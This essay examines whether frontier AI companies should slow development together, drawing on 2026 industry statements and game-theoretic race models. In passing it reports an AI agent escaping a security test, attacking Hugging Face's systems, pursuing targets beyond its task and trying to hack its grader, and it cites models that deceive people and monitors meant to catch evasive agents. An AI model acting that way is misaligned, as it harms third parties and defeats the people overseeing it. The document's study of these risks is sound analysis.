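# Should AI companies slow down together? The case for collective restraint and what it would require

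## How the question reached the AI companies

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each tries to finish its next system before its rivals finish theirs. During 2026, several of the people who run these companies said publicly that the pace should slow. But a company that slows down alone may only lose ground to those that carry on. Collective restraint means that competitors slow down together, by agreement or under a common rule. Calls for it have reached the AI companies since at least 2023.

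### The companies and the vocabulary

A model is the trained program at the centre of a product such as ChatGPT. A *frontier model* is a model, released or not, whose capability is at or near the highest anyone has reached. Unreleased models count because a company can test its strongest models and use them in its own research before releasing them. A *frontier company* trains frontier models.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), national security specialist Connor Martin named four top AI companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. A slightly longer list would include Meta, whose chief AI scientist has taken part in the debate alongside staff from the others. All five companies are American,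 which matters a good deal for what an agreement among them could achieve.

Much of the alarm in 2026 concerned *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If a model can do part of that work, its developer gets the next model sooner. The next model can then do a larger part, and the one after that may come sooner still.

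People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, partly because they define it differently. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reserves the term for a model that can build better versions of itself without human guidance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used it the same way and expected that stage soon, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used it for something already under way across the industry, namely AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Recursive self-improvement could therefore have begun by his definition but not by Pachocki's. Two months later, Amodei wrote of preventing "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests that he too distinguishes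 a partial form from a complete one.

Three more words cause most of the confusion in public argument.

*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said companies would keep training models and making technical progress. They would take enough time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

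A *pause* is a temporary halt to training or using certain models. It can cover one model, one company or the whole field.

A *ban* is a legal prohibition on building a class of AI systems, with no set end date. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Nobody can say when, if ever, the world will meet those conditions.

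In practice, pacing, a pause and a ban can be hard to tell apart. Martin argued against an "indefinite" pause, which differs from a ban mainly in that no law requires it. Senator Bernie Sanders has pressed for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal, and newspapers tend to report the two demands together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but said in the same passage that the industry needed to slow down. He was rejecting a pause and a ban and recommending pacing, which looks contradictory only if the three terms are treated as synonyms.

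### The 2023 letter

The first request to reach a wide public came on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter's 31,810 signatories include Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

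The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months jointly writing safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Meanwhile, policymakers would set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and settle who pays for harm that AI causes. Nine days after the letter, the organisers stressed in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

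The signatories also quoted OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. The signatories said that point had arrived.

The companies kept accelerating instead of pausing, and invested heavily in infrastructure. No government imposed the moratorium, although several took up AI policy with new urgency. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to changing their pace.

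In 2026, Amodei judged that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, and they were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying their dangers was like doing human psychology with bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing to do laboratory research on alignment, but it has less force against the rest of the 2023 programme. Regulators, auditors and liability rules take years to build, and work on them could have started without a more dangerous model. A different weakness of the letter was that its signatories required a pause that everyone joined and anyone could verify, but offered no way to achieve either.

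### The employees' statement and the Hugging Face incident

Three years later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers took up that gap in an appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later 1,171. Signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen from OpenAI, Meta's Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the statement.

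The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down or pause at that moment, but they wanted the option to exist in case it was needed. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier on purpose.

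The 2023 signatories had asked companies to stop, while the 2026 signatories asked a government to help build mechanisms for slowing down. The later request was easier to sign because an employee could support it without believing that the current pace was wrong, which probably explains part of its success. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which no single participant was willing to stop.

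A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) had escaped from a security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the failure had been its own, because milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

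### 12 September 2026

By early September, senior staff were giving warnings under their own names. On Sunday 6 September, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons. The same week, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed him. The US midterm elections were less than two months away, and members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI.

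Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reconstructed what happened on the following Saturday. At 10 a.m. Eastern time Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of about 3,800 words whose title takes up that of the employees' statement. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that the prevention of harm could keep up, and he added that progress would still seem fast. His plan has three steps:

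1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent outside assessors continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
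3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately and on its own. The other two steps depend on other people. Amodei acknowledged that the three steps need not happen strictly in order and that some might be much harder than others.

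Within about an hour, Musk quoted the essay on X and added, "Dario is right." Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz wrote that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct."

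Within nine hours, the leaders of four rival companies had endorsed the same idea, but the replies Berkowitz quoted contain no speed, no date and no condition under which anyone would hold back a model. Musk's was three words long. Hassabis explicitly left the details open, and those details include what "slow" means. Berkowitz reserved judgement until the companies had settled that and followed through.

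That night David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the pace of frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the public would know that this was another attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, or a manoeuvre for the election season. He and others in Silicon Valley also objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Berkowitz saw no comparable shift in attitude in China.

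### Two statements, two questions

After a White House accord encouraged outside evaluation across the industry, Anthropic and OpenAI each set out more specific positions in statements published on 30 November. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would set limits on speed. He also announced that the company had postponed training its next model until at least January. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and loosen them only as safeguards improve.

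Both statements mix two separate questions, whether the frontier companies *should* slow down and whether they *could* do so together. The first depends on how dangerous the present pace is, what people would do with the time and what they would lose by waiting. The second depends on what exactly the companies would limit, who would check, whether the law allows competitors to make such a deal, and what happens if someone stays outside it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's proposal, did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify that companies kept to it or what would follow if one did not.

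People have differed on whether the companies should slow down and on how they could do it. The signatories of 2023 were sure that the companies should slow down but proposed little on how, beyond a government moratorium. The employees of July 2026 left open whether the time had come to slow down and asked for the means to do it. In his dare, Sacks conflated the two questions by treating a company's willingness to slow down alone as the test of whether it believes in slowing down at all. That test is too strict, because a chief executive can sincerely want every company to slow down and still have strong reasons not to go first.

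## Why each company has a reason to go faster than all of them would choose

A company that finishes a better model a few months before its rivals wins customers, revenue and its choice of researchers. If rushing makes an accident more likely, most of the damage would fall on people who own no part of the company. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an *externality*, and they expect companies to produce too much of whatever causes it, as factories once produced too much smoke.

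The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim is harmed, but that harm never appears in the developer's accounts. Developers have less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is spread out, slow to appear or hard to trace.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an industry in which a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of every company. If three companies are worth the same, each counts only its own third of the industry's expected loss when it decides how fast to go, ignoring the losses to its rivals and to everyone outside the industry. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*.

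### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or to hold back. A company gets a payoff of 5 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. In each cell below, the company's own payoff comes first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

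If the rival holds back, racing brings the company 5 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 instead of 0. Racing is better either way, so the company can choose it without predicting what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Connor Martin used the term in the Council on Foreign Relations article to describe how the companies saw their position in September 2026, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

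The companies in this game don't have to be greedy or careless to race. A chief executive who says in public that 3 is better than 1 may mean it, and will still race. Exchanging promises does not help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise, whatever the other did. Repeated play can change that if each company can see what the other is doing, but in this game they choose only once.

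### Adding the harm

The payoffs so far leave out the reason for slowing down. Let *h* be the expected harm that a race does to each company, meaning the chance of a disaster multiplied by what the company would lose in it. Subtract *h* from every outcome in which anyone races. The company's own payoffs are now:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 | 0 − *h* |
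| **Company races** | 5 − *h* | 1 − *h* |

If its rival holds back, a company that races now gets 5 − *h*. When *h* is above 2, this is less than the 3 it would get by holding back too, so restraint is now the best reply to restraint. If its rival races, the company suffers *h* whatever it does, so racing still leaves it 1 better off. The game therefore has two stable outcomes when *h* is above 2, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

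Whether a company should hold back now depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(*h* − 1). When *h* is 3, the company needs to think its rival is more likely than not to hold back. When *h* is 6, any probability above one in five is enough. When *h* is just above 2, the company needs to be nearly certain.

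But *h* includes only the company's own loss. Suppose *h* is 1 for each company and the expected harm to everyone else is 100. Both companies still race, because 5 − 1 is more than 3. The public can therefore have an overwhelming interest in restraint while the companies remain in the original dilemma.

The arithmetic also assumes that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first has caused. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the single most capable model. But if each company that races adds risk, and the second adds more than 1 to the harm, a company does better to hold back even when its rival races.

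Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar result in a much richer game. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a sprint, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing can last when the risk is low. Both can last when the risk is moderate, as in the simple game with *h* above 2, and only pacing can last when the risk is high.

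The simple game has no equivalent of that last case, because racing is always the best reply to a racer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so a firm that pauses can count on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also favour pacing. But a race would still be possible even if safety research moved almost as fast as capability.

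### Racing to the precipice

Real companies also decide how much care to take while they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model around that choice, and most later work on AI races refers to it. It runs as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has some capability, a number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
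3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When *μ* is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.

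Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount gains that amount divided by *μ* in its chance of winning. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team's own success beats a rival's by *e*. The price is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. Gain and price balance when

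*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

When *μ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. Halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

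In most of the more recent models, having more companies increases the pressure to go faster. Gan finds that each additional company gives every company a stronger motive to race. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, in work summarised by the University of Chicago, start from the fact that resources spent on speed are not available for safety. According to Gan, they show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

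Information has a stranger effect. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and can be careful if it is strong, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes full precautions if it is far ahead but hardly any if it is barely ahead, however capable it is. When skill matters a lot, a narrow gap between the top two teams is more common than a field of weak teams, which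 is why full knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the top row. When skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the bottom row, full knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

Private knowledge also produces the one case in which adding teams makes the race safer. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to just over 1 percent, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak.

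The model is much simpler than reality. It has a finish line, each team chooses once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. But the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped during a security test, and their developer had not won the race.

### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

If knowing rivals' capabilities made a race more dangerous, companies would have to be careful about opening their laboratories to outside evaluators. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revisits whether it does, using a model of states developing a dangerous military technology. Its main change from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score always wins, is to add luck. A lead only improves the odds of winning, and a parameter *m*, the *decisiveness* of the race, sets by how much.

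When *m* is very large, the stronger side always wins and the 2013 result can return. As *m* falls, the result reverses, and a race becomes safer when each side knows the other's strength than when each knows only its own. In the example the researchers plotted, the switch comes at an *m* of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. A race can therefore be fairly decisive before openness makes it more dangerous.

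Openness has two opposite effects in this model. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are level cut back sharply on safety. If luck matters, reducing safety gives little advantage even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind. It put speed first and had its own satellite in orbit within four months. Soviet leaders also boasted about their long-range missiles but showed no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they do not test it, since the researchers chose them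 to fit.

How decisive the AI race is depends on how much a small lead is worth. If several companies with similar models can all earn well, the race is not very decisive and openness should calm it. Recursive self-improvement could make the race more decisive, because a slightly better model might soon build a much better one. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that competitors who expect rapid progress probably believe small leads are decisive, and the leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026 do expect rapid progress.

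The two models also cover only knowledge of the other side's strength, and their competitors choose once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

When Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, the outcome got worse. The more the loser's precautions matter to everyone's safety, the less care each side takes, because its care partly benefits its opponent and it can rely on the opponent's care. This version fits frontier companies better, since a model does not have to be the best in the world to do damage.

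There is a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Those behind chose unsafe development more often, and willingness to take risks alone did not explain the pattern. A laboratory game is very different from running a company, but the result suggests that ordinary people respond to rivalry roughly as the models assume.

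### How much speed competition might add

Gan is the only one of these modellers to estimate the effect in calendar time. In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power they may put into capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The delay lowers the risk because safety knowledge accumulates and makes each later level of capability less dangerous.

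Gan then separates two motives for racing, the hazard externality and the contest for commercial leadership. The contest accounts for more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and for less if the externality is removed first. Its average share across the two orders is 65 percent. Both motives disappear in an idealised case where every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research moves all of them forward, so the company is exposed to all the danger its research adds.

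Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario rather than as estimates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

Gan also infers the effect of the contest from what other motives leave unexplained. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and asks what could make that sensible. At that speed, one more month of delay would cut the accumulated hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the externality would justify forgoing a cut of only 0.75 points to save a month, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. But a company that raced because it thought the danger was small would leave the same gap. The model shows that rivalry could plausibly speed companies up by years,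 but not that rivalry is why they hurry.

### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that would help companies get out of such a game. Each factor changes either a payoff in the first table or the probability *p*.

| Factor | What changes in the game |
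|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks it likelier that the other will hold back |
| Shared upside | Holding back together pays more than 3 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less, so it pays more than 0 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays less than 5 |
| Shared downside | Racing together pays less than 1 |

In the original dilemma, trust alone doesn't change the incentive to race, because a company certain of its rival's restraint can still race and get 5. Trust begins to matter once the shared harm has changed the payoffs enough, which happens when *h* exceeds 2. The harm encourages restraint by reducing the advantage of racing alone and making racing together worse. But it also makes holding back riskier, because a company that does so alone gets −*h* instead of 0.

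Askell and colleagues point out that companies may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one company puts *h* at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, even if it is right about the danger, since 1 − 4 is better than −4. Agreement about the size of the risk may therefore matter more than goodwill, so the companies have a selfish reason to pay for shared research on the dangers.

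In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) before OpenAI did. This is one example of lowering exposure, since a rival that believed the promise would have had less to fear from taking its time. But a rival might not have believed it, because OpenAI would have decided whose values were compatible.

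### The pressures of 2026

By 2026 the numbers in the table stood for very large sums. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5 percent of US gross domestic product in 2027. Much of this goes into data centres, which a company has to pay for whether or not it has a new model to run in them. These commitments lower a company's payoff from holding back alone.

Stock market listings add to the reward for being ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The Associated Press named these listings among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition at home and abroad and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, ABC News, 2026). Investors want to see growth before they price a company, and having to show quick results makes a company less patient.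 In Fudenberg and Koh's game, impatience favours racing. OpenAI relieved some of this pressure for a while by putting off its listing past 2026, which shows that management still had a choice.

A company that delays releasing a model to test it more may lose market share to a less careful competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of computing power it gives to capability research finishes in about 22 months instead of 18. Four months is a modest delay for the sake of safety, but it is long enough for a close rival to take the lead.

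Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and that companies could gain time by coordinating their pace without sacrificing commercial advantage. Companies that slow down by the same amount do stay in the same order, but investors may care about more than rank. Martin noted that AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay, when the heads of four rival companies had just endorsed slowing down together. If investors were reacting to that prospect, they valued joint restraint less than continued racing. For them, the 3 in the table would be smaller than the 1, and there would be no dilemma because slowing down together would simply leave them worse off. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so the fall is weak evidence of what those two companies would lose.

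### Do courts, customers and reputation already reward safety?

Companies in most industries compete on speed without endangering the public. Drug makers gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they do not keep lowering their safety standards to beat each other. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because customers, courts and regulators penalize drug makers for their failures. A critic can fairly ask why the same pressures would not restrain AI companies.

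The game shows how powerful such forces could be. Suppose only a company that races faces a penalty, in the form of lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. If the penalty is more than 2, each company does better by holding back whether its rival holds back or races, so neither needs to trust the other. A catastrophe that hurts everyone equally cannot have this effect, however large, because a company cannot escape it by holding back.

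The critic is largely right about ordinary faults. A business that buys a model and finds that it leaks confidential files can switch to another supplier. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why the penalty may be weaker for graver dangers. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and its developer may not understand it either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. A court can take no more from a company than the company owns, so losses above that amount do not deter it. A lawsuit also comes after the damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. The penalty is therefore less reliable for the disasters that led people to ask for a slowdown than for small, frequent harms that somebody can trace.

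Companies are also made up of people, many of whom care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies seek only profit so they could study a bad case, and warned that treating companies this way can help make them behave this way. Some companies hope that good practices will attract staff and customers and lead rivals to adopt them too, an idea known as the race to the top.

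The payoff of 5 for racing alone may also be too high, because going first is not always best. A company that comes second can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. Askell and colleagues report that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they limit their own argument to cases where the leader has at least a moderate advantage. If followers can copy a frontier model cheaply, a company gains less by racing alone and has less reason to do it.

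### Can talk of a race create one?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, questions whether AI development is really a race. Many people are building AI as fast as they can, but this does not prove that speed serves their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling theirs in. She made a related point in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), arguing that one side can at least win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one.

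In terms of the game, Grace thinks *h* may be so large that a company wouldn't benefit from racing even if the others held back. If so, the companies face a stag hunt or a game in which restraint is easier still, and those that call restraint hopeless have misread their own interests. She is right that we can't tell whether racing benefits companies just by observing that they race. But companies act on the harm they expect, so a mistaken belief that racing benefits them can sustain a race as well as a correct one. Her argument supports trying to persuade companies that racing is against their interests, and that effort has to reach every serious competitor.

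Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also argued that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Societies have held back human cloning, genetic engineering and nuclear energy, and US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples show that valuable technologies can be delayed, but in several of them a regulator or a strong taboo held the technology back, and penicillin was delayed by a lack of attention, which is not true of frontier AI. They are better evidence that restraint is possible than that competing companies can manage it by themselves.

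According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, and Stephen Cave argued in 2018 that the story of an AI race carries risks of its own, whether or not anyone is racing. The trust threshold shows how the story could cause a race. At an *h* of 3, a company that gives its rival a 60 percent chance of holding back will hold back too. If speeches and headlines lower that figure to 40 percent, the company will race, and its rival will then have a real race to respond to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects to the view that racing is always the best choice, because one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race.

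Some people benefit from the idea that the United States is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting this idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), called the race with China largely a fiction and said the real race is mainly between companies based in the United States. His criticism weakens one popular excuse for speed, but the companies still face the dilemma of competing with each other.

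The payoffs also leave out the customers. In a price war, the companies would all be better off if they stopped cutting prices, but the public benefits from the cuts. Askell and colleagues use this example to show that some dilemmas between companies are good for everyone else, which is why antitrust law stops companies from agreeing to end them. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the companies' value and ignores both customers' gains from earlier products and the public's losses in a catastrophe. The companies' shared preference for a slower pace is therefore a poor reason for the public to want one, unless the harm avoided outweighs the benefits delayed.

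## What a slowdown would be for, and what it would cost

While a company holds back a better model, nobody can use it. Anyone who recommends a slowdown therefore has to say what people would do with the time. In 2023, Dario Amodei thought there was no good answer.

### What people would do with the time

By September 2026, Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent it on alignment. Current models can carry out long tasks by themselves, deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can study failures that they once had to imagine. Amodei called the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and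 tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

He also feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On that timeline, this could happen before anyone had finished the alignment work, so spending more on safety would not be enough unless capabilities also grew more slowly.

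Amodei also wants time so that society can have a say in how people use AI. This reason holds even if the alignment work turns out to be unnecessary. A model that does exactly what its owner wants could still put many people out of work or help a government watch its citizens, and engineers have no special authority to settle these questions. But a year or two is a short time in politics. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that meanwhile AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

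A year in which the companies merely waited would be wasted. To be worth having, an assessment period would have to produce something like this:

1. An explanation of the failures already on record. Researchers would reproduce the Hugging Face behaviour in a sealed setting, trace it to something in the training, and show that a different training method prevents it in the next model too.
2. Tests that a dangerous model fails. One way to check the tests is to train some models with hidden faults on purpose and see whether auditors can pick them out.
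3. A known catch rate for the systems that monitor AI agents, including agents that try to avoid detection.
4. Conditions for going on, which the companies write down before the results come in, along with the results that would make them stop.
5. A decision by someone with public authority on how much risk is acceptable and who pays if things go wrong.

Researchers might manage the first three in a year or two, or they might discover that they can't, which would also be useful to know. The fourth needs no research, but companies have the most reason to avoid it. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Unless the company decides in advance what evidence would convince it, people with a lot of money at stake will be judging the evidence as it arrives.

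### Signs that safety work is falling behind

Nobody has measured safety and capability on the same scale. The evidence that safety is falling behind capability comes from several separate measurements, most of which cover only capability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed one of these in November 2026. Developers train a model to predict text before they teach it to hold a conversation or solve problems. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI had tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training, and published the logarithm of each model's perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores. Log perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times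 as fast.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a less alarming explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and need not continue. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that two broader indices of capability show no matching break. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

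METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own part in the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret it.

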